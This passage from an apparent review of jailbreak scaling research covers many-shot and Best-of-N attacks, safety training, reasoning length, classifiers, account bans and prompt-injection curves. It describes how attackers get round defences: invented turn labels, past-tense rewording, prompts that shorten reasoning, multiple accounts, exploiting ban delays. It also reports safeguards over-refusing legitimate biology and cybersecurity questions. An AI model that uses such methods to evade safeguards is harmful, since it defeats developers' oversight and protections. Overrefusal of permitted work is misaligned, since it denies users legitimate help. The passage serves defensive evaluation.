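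Curves for a known attack also allow comparisons between models, provided that the requests, judge and number of attempts are the same. But the ranking may change with a different attack. After 6,000 attempts, plain Best-of-N had succeeded on 74 per cent of requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 58 per cent with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The combined attack succeeded more often with Gemini, on 94 per cent of requests compared with 89 per cent for Claude, although the two models faced different opening texts. The ranking also reversed in Feng and colleagues' results, where GPT-4.1-mini resisted ADV-LLM much better than Llama-3.1-8B did but was slightly more vulnerable to Jailbreak-R1.

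Comparing two versions of the same model is safer because they differ in fewer ways. But if the developer trained the newer version to refuse the attack used in the test, the measured budget will rise even if the model is no better at resisting other attacks.

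## Does safety training or longer reasoning flatten the curves?

A developer can make the model itself harder to jailbreak by training it further or having it reason for longer before it answers. Both methods can increase the number of attempts or shots an attacker needs, but the gain lasts against an attacker who can use many more only if the method flattens the curve rather than shifting it. In experiments on many-shot prompts, ordinary safety training shifted the curve, while training on long attacks flattened it over the lengths tested. Longer reasoning helped most when the model had a clear rule to follow.

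### Safety training and the many-shot curve

If the floor K is zero, the many-shot law is a straight line on logarithmic axes:

log(NLL) = log C − γ·log n

Anil and colleagues tracked the intercept, log C, and the shot exponent, γ, through the two usual stages of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a separate preference model scores the answers the model writes. Both stages raised the intercept, so harmful answers became less likely when the prompt held few or no examples. But neither stage lowered the exponent, so each doubling of the examples still cut the NLL by about the same percentage.

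The team then trained models on the attack itself. They used supervised training to pair many-shot prompts of up to ten shots with harmless answers, then tested the model on prompts of up to 30 shots. They also used reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet been through it. They replaced the usual harmful requests in its training with many-shot prompts of up to ten shots, so that the preference model would give any compliance a lower score. In both experiments, the intercept rose and the exponent hardly changed. Increasing the share of many-shot attacks in the reinforcement training, up to half of all prompts, made no clear difference.

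The supervised training flattened the curve for harmless answers. Examples of them in the prompt no longer made a harmless answer more likely, presumably because the model now gave one anyway. Examples of harmful answers still made a harmful answer more likely, so the model still learned from a prompt that contradicted its training.

### When a shift is enough

Anil and colleagues thought that a higher intercept, log C, might protect a model with a limited context window. Raising it by 1 multiplies the shots needed for a given NLL by e^(1/γ), which is about 28 when γ is 0.3. An attack that took 100 shots would then take about 2,800, so examples alone would not be enough if the window held only 1,000 shots.

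The protection weakens once the attacker adds another jailbreak. In the team's tests, a simple change of wording lowered the whole curve. If such a change lowers log C by half a unit, the number of shots needed falls by a factor of about 5.3, to 530 in the example, and the attack fits in the context window again. The team therefore doubted that a defence would last unless it lowered the exponent or raised K. A higher K would limit the probability of a harmful answer however long the prompt, but none of their training changed K significantly.

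However, the NLL of these prewritten answers depends mostly on their exact wording. Making compliance a hundred times rarer would add only 4.6 to the NLL, and the values plotted for the targeted training range from about 240 to 330. The exponent could therefore stay the same even if the attack had stopped working in practice.

### Training on longer attacks

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), Ackerman and Panickssery reported a more hopeful result. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations, a few number puzzles, and many-shot attacks followed by a proper answer.

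They combined this with input cleaning, in which the software removes the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. An attacker can still mark the turns with invented labels, so half of the attacks in the training data used such labels. The table gives the slope of the NLL curve for attacks with invented labels, before and after fine-tuning, and the share of inappropriate answers to the longest prompts, averaged over two automated judges. The longest prompts had 48 shots, or 28 for harmful questions C. A negative slope means more examples make the bad answer more likely.

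| Test set | Slope, cleaning only | Slope, cleaning and tuning | Bad answers, no defence | Cleaning only | Tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions A | −0.022 | −0.013 | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful questions B | −0.003 | 0.003 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions C | −0.007 | 0.001 | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.005 | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

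For insults, fine-tuning removed the downward slope and left the intercept at 0.37. The earlier team had found the opposite. Without cleaning, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001. The training data included insults and questions from set A but nothing from sets B or C, so the protection carried over to new questions.

The NLL slope is also a poor guide to how often an attack succeeds. For insults, the slope was only −0.013, but the untuned model's share of insulting answers rose from about 2 per cent with no examples to 96.5 per cent with 48.

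Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded because their training data included attacks with invented labels, but prompt length may matter as much. Their training prompts had between 8 and 65 shots for insults and between 8 and 49 for harmful questions, so no test prompt was longer than the longest attacks in training. The earlier team trained on ten shots and tested on 30. The newer result shows that training can flatten the curve over the lengths it covers, but not what happens with longer prompts.

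For set A, where some slope remained, the pair estimated that attacks on the tuned model would start to succeed at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. By their account, this is four times the model's context window of 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so an attacker may well be able to fit 256 shots in a prompt.

The training did little harm to ordinary in-context learning in the one task that tested it. The model had to work out from up to 64 examples that it should label each digit in a string as odd or even, and it did so as well as before. That task resembles the number puzzles in the training data, so it is a fairly easy test. The tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original, and its score on a standard conversation test hardly changed (7.73 against 7.85 out of 10). In long harmless conversations, though, the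 judges preferred the original model's answers more than twice as often as the tuned model's.

Cleaning alone stopped nearly all the attacks that used harmful questions. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this is partly because such a small model cannot understand unfamiliar labels. A larger model might follow them easily, as Claude 2.0 did in the original experiments.

### Short attacks in training, long attacks in use

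Training on long attacks takes a lot of compute, so it would help if training on short ones could give enough protection. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that it can, for a different attack. They trained five open models to refuse harmful requests that ended in a string found by GCG. Training on 20-token strings cut the success rate of strings of up to 120 tokens by at least 30 per cent in every experiment.

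Attack success rose with the ratio √M/m, where M is the length of the attacker's string and m is the length of the strings used in training. If only this ratio matters, doubling m lets the model withstand strings four times as long. The team proved a bound of this form for a simplified network that learns linear relationships, and the tests on real models were consistent with it.

The same rule does not seem to apply to many-shot prompts. If it did, training on ten shots should have protected against roughly 100, but in Anil's experiments harmful answers kept getting more likely up to 30 shots. An optimized string and a list of examples probably work in different ways. The results are also hard to compare directly, because one team measured success rates and the other measured NLL.

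### A refusal at the end of the prompt

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen and colleagues report that two existing training methods, MTSA and MUSE, reduced the success rate of many-shot jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B from 63.5 per cent to 28 and 25 per cent respectively. These figures cover a single prompt length, so we cannot tell from them whether the curve became flatter. MUSE also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused, from 9 to 28 per cent in one test.

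The simpler method adds one fixed example of a refusal after the user's request. This kept attack success at or below about 4 per cent on four models from 32 to 256 shots. Without the example, success on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 22 to 39.5 per cent over the same range. Success also rose on newer models, to 10.7 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1 per cent on DeepSeek-V3. The method works much better when the example comes at the end of the prompt. On Llama, attack success was 58 per cent with the example at the start, 42.5 per cent in the middle and 4.2 per cent at the end.

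This agrees with an older test by Anil and colleagues, who found that examples of refusal at the start of a 205-shot prompt cut success only from 61 to 54 per cent. Warnings placed both before and after the prompt cut it to 2 per cent. A curve that stays flat over an eightfold range of shots is a better result than a curve that shifts, but Chen's team used existing attacks, and an attacker who knew about the added refusal could look for a prompt that counteracts it.

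### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They did not train the models against the attacks.

The paper's clearest results come from arithmetic problems. The prompt told the model to ignore a marked passage and solve a problem. The attacker filled that passage with worked examples with wrong answers, such as 42 every time or the right answer plus one. Longer many-shot attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed length the success rate fell towards zero as the model used more computation for reasoning. In one version, the success rate first rose with more reasoning, apparently because a model with very little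 time to reason could not work out what the attacker wanted.

An attacker therefore needs a longer prompt against a model that reasons for longer. The team plotted success as a heatmap and did not fit exponents, so it is unclear whether the curve also became flatter.

On harmful requests, more reasoning made the models substantially safer against a collection of 35 known jailbreaks. Many-shot prompts succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on ordinary harmful requests, but up to 25 per cent when the attacker put the request in the past tense, and extra reasoning did not seem to help. It also did not help against an attacking language model, which could revise its prompt up to 25 times and usually succeeded within a few attempts.

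Zaremba and colleagues blame much of this on unclear rules. More reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but it cannot fill gaps in the rule itself. The attacking model often removed the harmful purpose from a request, so the answer contained general information that OpenAI's policy might allow but the automated judge still marked as harmful. If the policy does allow such answers, the models were following their rules and the judge was too strict.

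The team also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The team collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried them on the other levels.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

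The average number of attempts needed for a successful jailbreak roughly doubled, from 11 at the lowest level to 23 at the highest. Each average is uncertain by about a fifth because it is based on 20 successes, and the three middle levels are indistinguishable. An attacker is unlikely to give up over 12 more attempts, so this gain is small compared with the others in this field. The averages also don't show how the tail of the curve changed.

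Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made the models reason less, which raised the success of 64-shot attacks, mainly on o1-mini. At most levels of reasoning, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of cases where the model reasoned longest, apparently because it got stuck in an unproductive loop. A long chain of reasoning is therefore not evidence that a particular answer is safe, even though allowing more reasoning helps on average.

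### Reasoning that an attacker can read

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 12 open models, with limits on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Longer reasoning helped against prompt injection. QwQ-32B ignored about 35 per cent of the injected instructions at the shortest limit and 75 per cent at the longest. Longer reasoning made almost no difference on directly harmful requests, of which Qwen3-8B refused about 70 per cent at every limit. The OpenAI result on harmful requests therefore also holds with other models and a different judge.

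OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, but many open models show theirs. When Wu and colleagues counted harmful text in the reasoning as a failure, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. On harmful requests, safety fell by 20 to 40 per cent between the shortest and longest reasoning limits. On prompt injection, one model's score fell from about 90 per cent to below 20 per cent.

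The explanation is similar to that for repeated attempts. If every token has a chance of at least q of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, the chance that L tokens reveal something harmful is at least 1 − (1 − q)^L, which rises with L. A developer who shows the reasoning gives the attacker many more chances in a single attempt. But a harmful phrase in a chain of reasoning may be of little use, so these figures probably overstate the danger.

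*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. If so, models that are already robust would gain the most, and reasoning would add to safety training without replacing it.

### Repeated attempts on a reasoning model

In comments on their Best-of-N paper, Hughes and colleagues report one result for a reasoning model under repeated attempts. After 3,000 attempts per request, the attack had succeeded on 69.2 per cent of requests with o1-mini, compared with nearly 90 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. Going by the published curve for GPT-4o-mini, an attacker reaches 69 per cent on that model in about 155 attempts, so o1-mini took roughly 19 times as many.

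A single data point doesn't show how steep a curve is. The team adds that the curve for o1-mini looked much like the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The exponent is about 0.27 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and above 0.4 for GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that o1-mini's curve was flatter than GPT-4o-mini's as well as lower. But the two OpenAI models may differ in more than their reasoning. Attackers also still succeeded against o1-mini on more than two thirds of the requests.

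Hughes and colleagues also say that circuit breaking changed the exponent on Llama 3 "a bit", which is some evidence that a change inside the model can flatten the attempt curve. They thought training on Best-of-N prompts might only shift the curve, as the many-shot training had done, but had not tried it.

### The computation a defence needs

A shift can still be worth having if the developer needs less compute to produce it than the attacker needs to overcome it. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues measured both amounts for models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, most of which classified text, for example as spam or not spam. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked the current version of a model, added the successful and unsuccessful attack texts to its training data, and trained it again. On several tasks, five rounds reduced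 attack success from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent.

They then plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2 per cent success rate against the computation used for training, with logarithmic scales on both axes. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the training computation doubles the computation the attacker needs. The slope was below 1 at every model size. If it were 0.5, a developer would have to use four times as much training computation to double what the attacker needs. Because the plot covers only one success rate, it shows how far training shifts the attack curve at that point but not whether training flattens the curve.

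The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more resources than defending it, though this extrapolates beyond the sizes tested. Training against strings at the end of a text helped large models resist strings placed slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (October 2026) used the same data to study how the computation needed for defence grows with model size. Canale registered the method and decision rule before looking at the results, which prevents an author from choosing an analysis to suit them. The study covers eight spam classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For each, Canale found how much computation adversarial training used before GCG's success rate fell to 10 per cent and stayed there.

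The computation needed for defence grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95 per cent interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model twice as large needed about 1.5 times as much. In this family, the computation used for the original training doubles when model size doubles, so defence added about 0.3 per cent for the smallest model and 0.03 per cent for the largest. On three other tasks the power was between 0.35 and 0.49, though one result was too uncertain to classify.

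The true exponent may be higher. Howe's team gave the smallest models 60 rounds of training and the largest only five, and the training attacks grew stronger more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks this probably made the small models harder to attack, and so made the growth look too slow. On the four smallest models, which all had the same training, the estimate was 0.25, but its interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87.

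This power describes how the resources a developer needs to hold off an attack of fixed strength change with model size. Unlike the attempt and shot exponents, it does not show how quickly success rises as the attacker uses more resources. The result also depends on the training method. When the developer trained on random strings instead of GCG strings, no model of any size reached the 10 per cent target.

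### Newer models

Two reports from 2026 show how current models respond to persistent attackers, though neither gives an exponent. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used TAP, an automated attack that revises its prompts step by step. The first step produced 247 of TAP's 477 successes on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on the newer Fable 5.1, and by the third step new successes were far fewer. The study concludes that further refinement has diminishing returns and that the models' deeper refusals are stable.

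Diminishing returns are compatible with a power law, because any mixture of easy and hard requests produces them. A few refinement steps are not enough to show that the remaining requests are safe.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives both the success rate of single attempts and the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Training had made each attempt unlikely to succeed, but with repeated attempts an automated search still broke most of the scenarios outside biology and chemistry, in areas that included cyberattacks and influence operations. In biology and chemistry, it broke fewer than half.

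## What do filters, monitoring and limits on attempts change?

Developers also protect the model with external defences, including classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring that looks for misuse across many messages, and limits on what one account can send. In comments on their Best-of-N paper, Hughes and colleagues said they expected input and output classifiers to change the slope of the attempt curve significantly, and planned to measure the effect next.

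Checking this would require two curves for the same attack on the same requests, one with the classifiers on and one with them off. The tests that developers have published since then mostly don't make this comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots jailbreak results against the number of attempts, but with the production classifiers off. Anthropic has run tests with its classifiers on, but it mainly counts the weaknesses that human testers find.

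### When a classifier flattens the curve

As in the earlier filter example, let g be the chance that an attempt gets past the classifier, so an attempt succeeds with probability g·p. If g is 1 per cent for every request, the attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to reach any given success rate. In the earlier Beta example, 100 attempts broke 74 per cent of the list. Breaking the same share with this classifier in place would take about 10,000. The classifier shifts the curve but leaves the exponent at 0.4.

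A classifier flattens the curve only if it blocks some requests much more reliably than others. In the Beta example, the share of requests with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b. Suppose the share with g below x is proportional to x^c, and that g and p are independent. If c is smaller than b, the share with g·p below x is roughly proportional to x^c, because most of the hardest requests are now hard because of the classifier. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then falls as N^(−c). With b = 0.4 and c = 0.2, halving that share takes 32 times as many attempts, instead of about six times as many without the classifier. If c is larger than b, the exponent is still b, which depends on the model's own refusals.

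A classifier that blocks every version of some requests makes the success rate level off below 100% as attempts increase. This can happen when the test list mixes topics and the classifier covers only one of them. If it blocks everything about biology and ignores fraud, attackers will eventually succeed on the fraud requests and none of the biology ones. The height of the plateau then depends mainly on what share of the list the testers gave to biology.

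Hughes and colleagues' expectation is therefore plausible for classifiers that target particular topics. But blocking 99 per cent of attempts is not enough to stop jailbreak success from growing with the number of attempts.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a language model generates from a constitution, a written list of rules about what content is permitted and forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two kinds of test. In one, people looked for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. An automated grader checked whether each answer covered a minimum number of topics from a list of relevant ones. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers as detailed as the unguarded model's.

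The other test used 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. They succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent of the time with them.

These results come from different versions of the system. The human testers attacked an early version that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The 4.4 per cent figure comes from an improved version, which raised refusals on ordinary user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. The paper therefore doesn't show that the improved version would withstand 3,000 hours of human attacks.

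The 4.4 per cent is also a rate for single prompts, so it says little about an attacker who keeps trying.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares the older design with three newer ones. The older one used separate classifiers for the input and the output, so an answer that looked harmless on its own could get through. The newer ones use an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The production version first applies a linear probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute.

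This arrangement saves a lot of computation. For example, if the first stage uses 1 per cent as much computation as the model and passes 5 per cent of exchanges to a second stage that uses 40 per cent, the two stages together add an average of 3 per cent. The drawback is that the second stage never checks an attack that the first stage misses, so the developer has to make the first stage easy to trigger.

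| | 2025 system | 2026 production system |
|---|---|---|
| Human testing | Over 3,000 hours, on an early version | Over 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreak as detailed as the unguarded model | None found | None found |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |
| Computation | 23.7% more than the model alone | One fortieth of the cost of the team's basic exchange classifier |

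Testers of the 2026 system sent about 198,000 queries and found one high-risk vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand queries. The 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate runs from about one in 8 million queries to one in 36,000. This rate differs from p because a vulnerability is a method that may work repeatedly, and because the testers learned from their failures, so their queries were not independent attempts at one request.

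The team chose discoveries per thousand queries as its main measure because testers had put different amounts of effort into the four systems. It counted queries only from people whose queries the classifier refused more than 5 per cent of the time, since others might have joined the programme to use the model normally. A weaker classifier refuses less, so more genuine testers fall below 5 per cent and their queries are left out, which raises the rate for the same number of discoveries. This favours the stricter system, though the effect may be small.

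### The cost to harmless users

A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent means that one message in 2,000 is refused. These refusals aren't spread evenly across users, so a biologist may see them every day while a historian may never see one.

Independent tests of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 found that its safeguards affected some subjects much more than others. When the safeguards are triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8 per cent of the tasks in the main index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. These benchmarks contain far more technical questions than ordinary traffic does, so the results don't contradict the 0.05 per cent figure, which comes from a particular classifier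 system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though the classifiers still block some legitimate work.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, and Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic could therefore test how those safeguards affect the slope of the curve by running the same attack on both, with the same requests and judge.

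### A warning around the prompt

One easy defence is to add warning text to the prompt. Anil and colleagues placed warnings around a 205-shot prompt, which cut the attack's success rate on questions about deception from 61 to 2 per cent. Shorter prompts showed a similar pattern.

That is a larger reduction than many trained defences achieve, but the experiment was small. The 2 per cent success rate is for one attempt per question. If every attempt on every question had that chance of success, 35 attempts at a question would give an attacker about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The test also used the ordinary many-shot prompt, and an attacker who knew about the warning might be able to counteract it.

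The team did not test side effects and said that later work should. A developer who attached the warning to every prompt would also attach it to harmless ones, such as a teacher's prompt containing 200 marked essays or a company's containing 200 sample customer replies. The model might refuse these prompts or give less weight to their examples, which would damage the in-context learning that makes long prompts useful. A fair test would measure how well the model does ordinary many-example tasks with and without the warning, and how often it refuses harmless requests that mention crime or weapons.

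### Limits on attempts

A rate limit limits how many queries an account can send in a given time. At 100 queries a day, 10,000 attempts take 100 days on one account or one day on 100 accounts. The limit therefore matters most to an attacker who is in a hurry and can't easily open more accounts.

Price alone does little to limit attempts. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so 10,000 attempts would cost about $208 if each used 100 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

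Account bans can do more. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a repost of an OpenAI statement, says that OpenAI may disable an account, ban the same user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what this can achieve. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p and independently leads to a ban with chance d. Attempts that lead to neither change nothing, so the chance of a success before the ban is approximately

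p/(p + d)

If each attempt has probability p of succeeding and probability d of getting the account banned, an attacker's chance of success per account is p / (p + d − p·d). The p·d term is subtracted because one attempt can do both. With p at 0.1 per cent and d at 1 per cent, the chance is about 9 per cent. Without bans, the same attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually.

If the attacker can open k accounts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

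1 − [d/(p + d)]^k

| Accounts | p = 0.1%, d = 1% | p = 0.01%, d = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | 61% | 9% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% |

For a 50% chance of success, the attacker needs eight accounts in the first case and 70 in the second. Bans do not change p, so the attacker still needs the same number of attempts on average, but must replace the account about once every 100 attempts. If a new account costs $5, that adds 5 cents to the price of each attempt. A ban therefore caps the number of attempts for someone with only one account. For someone who can buy more, it raises the cost of the attack by a constant factor, which shifts the curve when the budget is measured in money.

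Bans best protect the requests on a list that are hardest to break. In the Beta example with d at 1 per cent, an attacker breaks about 65 per cent of the list with one account per request and about 89 per cent with ten.

### Errors and delays in banning

A developer can't simply raise d, because monitors also flag innocent people. Suppose a harmless message has a 0.01 per cent chance of triggering a ban. Someone who sends 1,000 messages a year then has a 10 per cent chance of losing the account. If the developer bans only after three flags, that chance falls to about one in 6,500, provided the flags are independent, but the attacker's chance of success per account rises from 9 to 25 per cent. This is a good trade for most users. It protects a biologist less if her normal work keeps triggering the monitor, because her flags aren't independent.

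A delay in banning an attacker can matter more than the detector's accuracy. OpenAI explains in its account of the work that led to GPT-6 Astra that its safeguards include detection that runs offline, after the conversation. In the example, an attacker who could make another 1,000 attempts between the flag and the ban would raise the chance of success per account from 9 to 67 per cent. A rate limit helps by reducing the number of attempts an attacker can make during the delay.

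OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher-risk. This lowers p after suspicious behaviour, so the attacker's later attempts are less likely to succeed than earlier ones. Forecasts that assume a fixed p would overestimate the attacker's success on that account. But the attacker may be able to restore the original p by opening a new account.

Monitoring also requires records. A developer that kept none could still screen each exchange, but would struggle to recognise 1,000 variations of the same request spread over a week. Fable users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

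OpenAI argues in its GPT-5.6 system card that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the whole chain. In the ban model, an attacker who needs three separate successes before a ban has only a 0.08 per cent chance on one account. This protection depends on the attacker having to start again after each ban. An attacker who can save each answer and continue from a new account would be banned about 30 times on average before getting three successes, compared with ten times for one. A universal jailbreak weakens the protection further because, once it works for the first step, it is likely to work for the others.

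### Limits on the prompt

For many-shot attacks, the equivalent measure is a limit on prompt length. At about 340 tokens per example, a limit of 8,000 tokens would leave room for roughly 23 of Anil and colleagues' examples. In their deception test, prompts of about that length succeeded less than a quarter as often as prompts with 205 examples, so the limit would have prevented most of the attack's gain. It would also have blocked every user whose document exceeded the limit.

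An interface can instead block invented dialogue, as chat sites such as ChatGPT already did in 2024. This barely affects ordinary users. But developers who build products on a model's programming interface (API) have good reasons to supply earlier turns of a conversation, and an attacker may be able to write the dialogue as plain text within a single message. The results with unusual labels suggest that some models would still learn from dialogue written this way.

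Neither restriction affects Best-of-N, because its prompts are short and contain no invented conversation history. Limits on attempts do little against a many-shot prompt that works the first time.

### What recent system cards report

The attempt curves that developers publish for recent models are mostly about prompt injection, which differs from jailbreaking in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, while in an indirect prompt injection it is a third party, and the user whose agent reads the hidden instructions is the victim. (OpenAI also tests "direct" injection, where a user tries to override the instructions of the developer who built the product.)

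A developer can limit or ban the account a jailbreaker uses to make attempts. In a prompt injection, someone who plants a malicious web page gets an attempt each time an agent reads it, and banning the account that read it would punish the victim. But the attacker may never see the model's response, and so may learn less from a failed attempt. A curve of prompt-injection success against number of attempts therefore doesn't measure how well a model resists jailbreaks.

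The table collects published rates for indirect prompt injection, including the Opus 4.5 results from the first section. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's system card of February 2026, and the GPT figures come from Gray Swan tests reported in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Very strong attacks | 4.7% at 1 attempt, 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
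| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, safeguards off | 17.8% at 1 attempt, 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, safeguards on | 57.1% at 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, safeguards off | 0% at 200 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, tool use and computer use | 27.0% at 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tool use and computer use | 8.5% at 15 attempts |

The tests use different attacks and tasks, so the table can't be used to rank Claude against GPT. The setting can matter more than anything else even for one model, as the two Opus 4.6 results without safeguards show. The zero for coding is a strong result, but 200 failed attempts on any single scenario rule out only a p above about 1.5 per cent.

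The computer-use results come closest to the measurement that Hughes and colleagues had in mind. A power law through the two points without safeguards reaches an attack success rate (ASR) of 57.1 per cent between 13 and 21 attempts, depending on whether it describes 1 − ASR or −log(ASR). With safeguards, attackers still reached that rate, but after 200 attempts, so the safeguards multiplied the attempts needed to reach it by roughly 10 to 15. One point with safeguards isn't enough to tell whether they shifted the curve or flattened it.

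After 15 attempts, attack success reached 27.0 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent on GPT-6 Astra. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need at least 53 attempts to reach 27.0 per cent on Astra, which is at least a 3.5-fold improvement on this benchmark. This lower limit doesn't assume a particular curve, because a mixture of easy and hard scenarios can only slow progress as attempts accumulate. However, Gray Swan drew its 1,810 attacks from competitions held earlier in 2026, so they were not designed for Astra.

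OpenAI's own automated tests give higher figures. The model resisted indirect injection on 99.79 per cent of individual queries, up from 96.23 per cent, so the failure rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. For direct injection, resistance reached 99.99 per cent. These figures are averages per query, and they don't show whether the remaining failures come from a few weak scenarios or are spread across all of them.

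OpenAI tests jailbreaks by number of attempts, using automated attackers that converse with the model and adapt to its answers. The model passes a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the plotted quantity corresponds to 1 − ASR@N. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had not used in its training. The curve covers only this adaptive family of attacks, and it measures the model with the classifiers off. On a separate set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

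For Gemini, the independent tester FAR.AI has published the cost of a jailbreak rather than success rates by number of attempts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Google has since released Gemini 4, so the Gemini estimate may be out of date.

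Fixed templates that disguise a harmful request, such as codes, ciphers and role-play, now seem to achieve little against the strongest models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the full version of the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, used 7,826 harmful requests and had every apparent success judged again independently. The templates succeeded in at most 0.2 per cent of about 50,000 attempts on each model. If those attempts were spread evenly, each request received only about six, too few to show what would happen after 1,000. Almost all of the successes came from attacks that revised their prompts after a refusal.

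### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures safeguards by how long its experts take to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the first system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the second. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

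The time a jailbreak takes varies greatly with the topic and the type of access. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, at about 15 times easier to break. AISI also found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), and attributes differences in resistance mainly to the effort companies put into their defences. The near-zero correlation conflicts somewhat with the earlier finding that attacks fail more often against more capable targets, though that study also varied the attacker's ability.

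The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. In another test, the team used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to an unnamed system until it gave full instructions for making a lethal mixture. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

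Hours of work and number of attempts are different measures of an attacker's effort. In Best-of-N, each attempt uses about the same resources and is another independent chance to succeed at the same request. An expert can spend an hour reading about earlier attacks, studying refusals or writing a program that sends thousands of queries. Testers of the 2026 Constitutional Classifiers averaged about 116 queries an hour, which would be about 800 attempts in seven hours. An automated attack could make many times more in the same period.

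A universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to develop can also be used on many requests and shared, whereas an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at one request gets an answer to that request and may have to start again on the next. Once a jailbreak is shared, the next attacker may need only minutes. AISI's 10-minute result relied on a publicly known vulnerability, so the expert's time did not include the work of whoever first discovered it.

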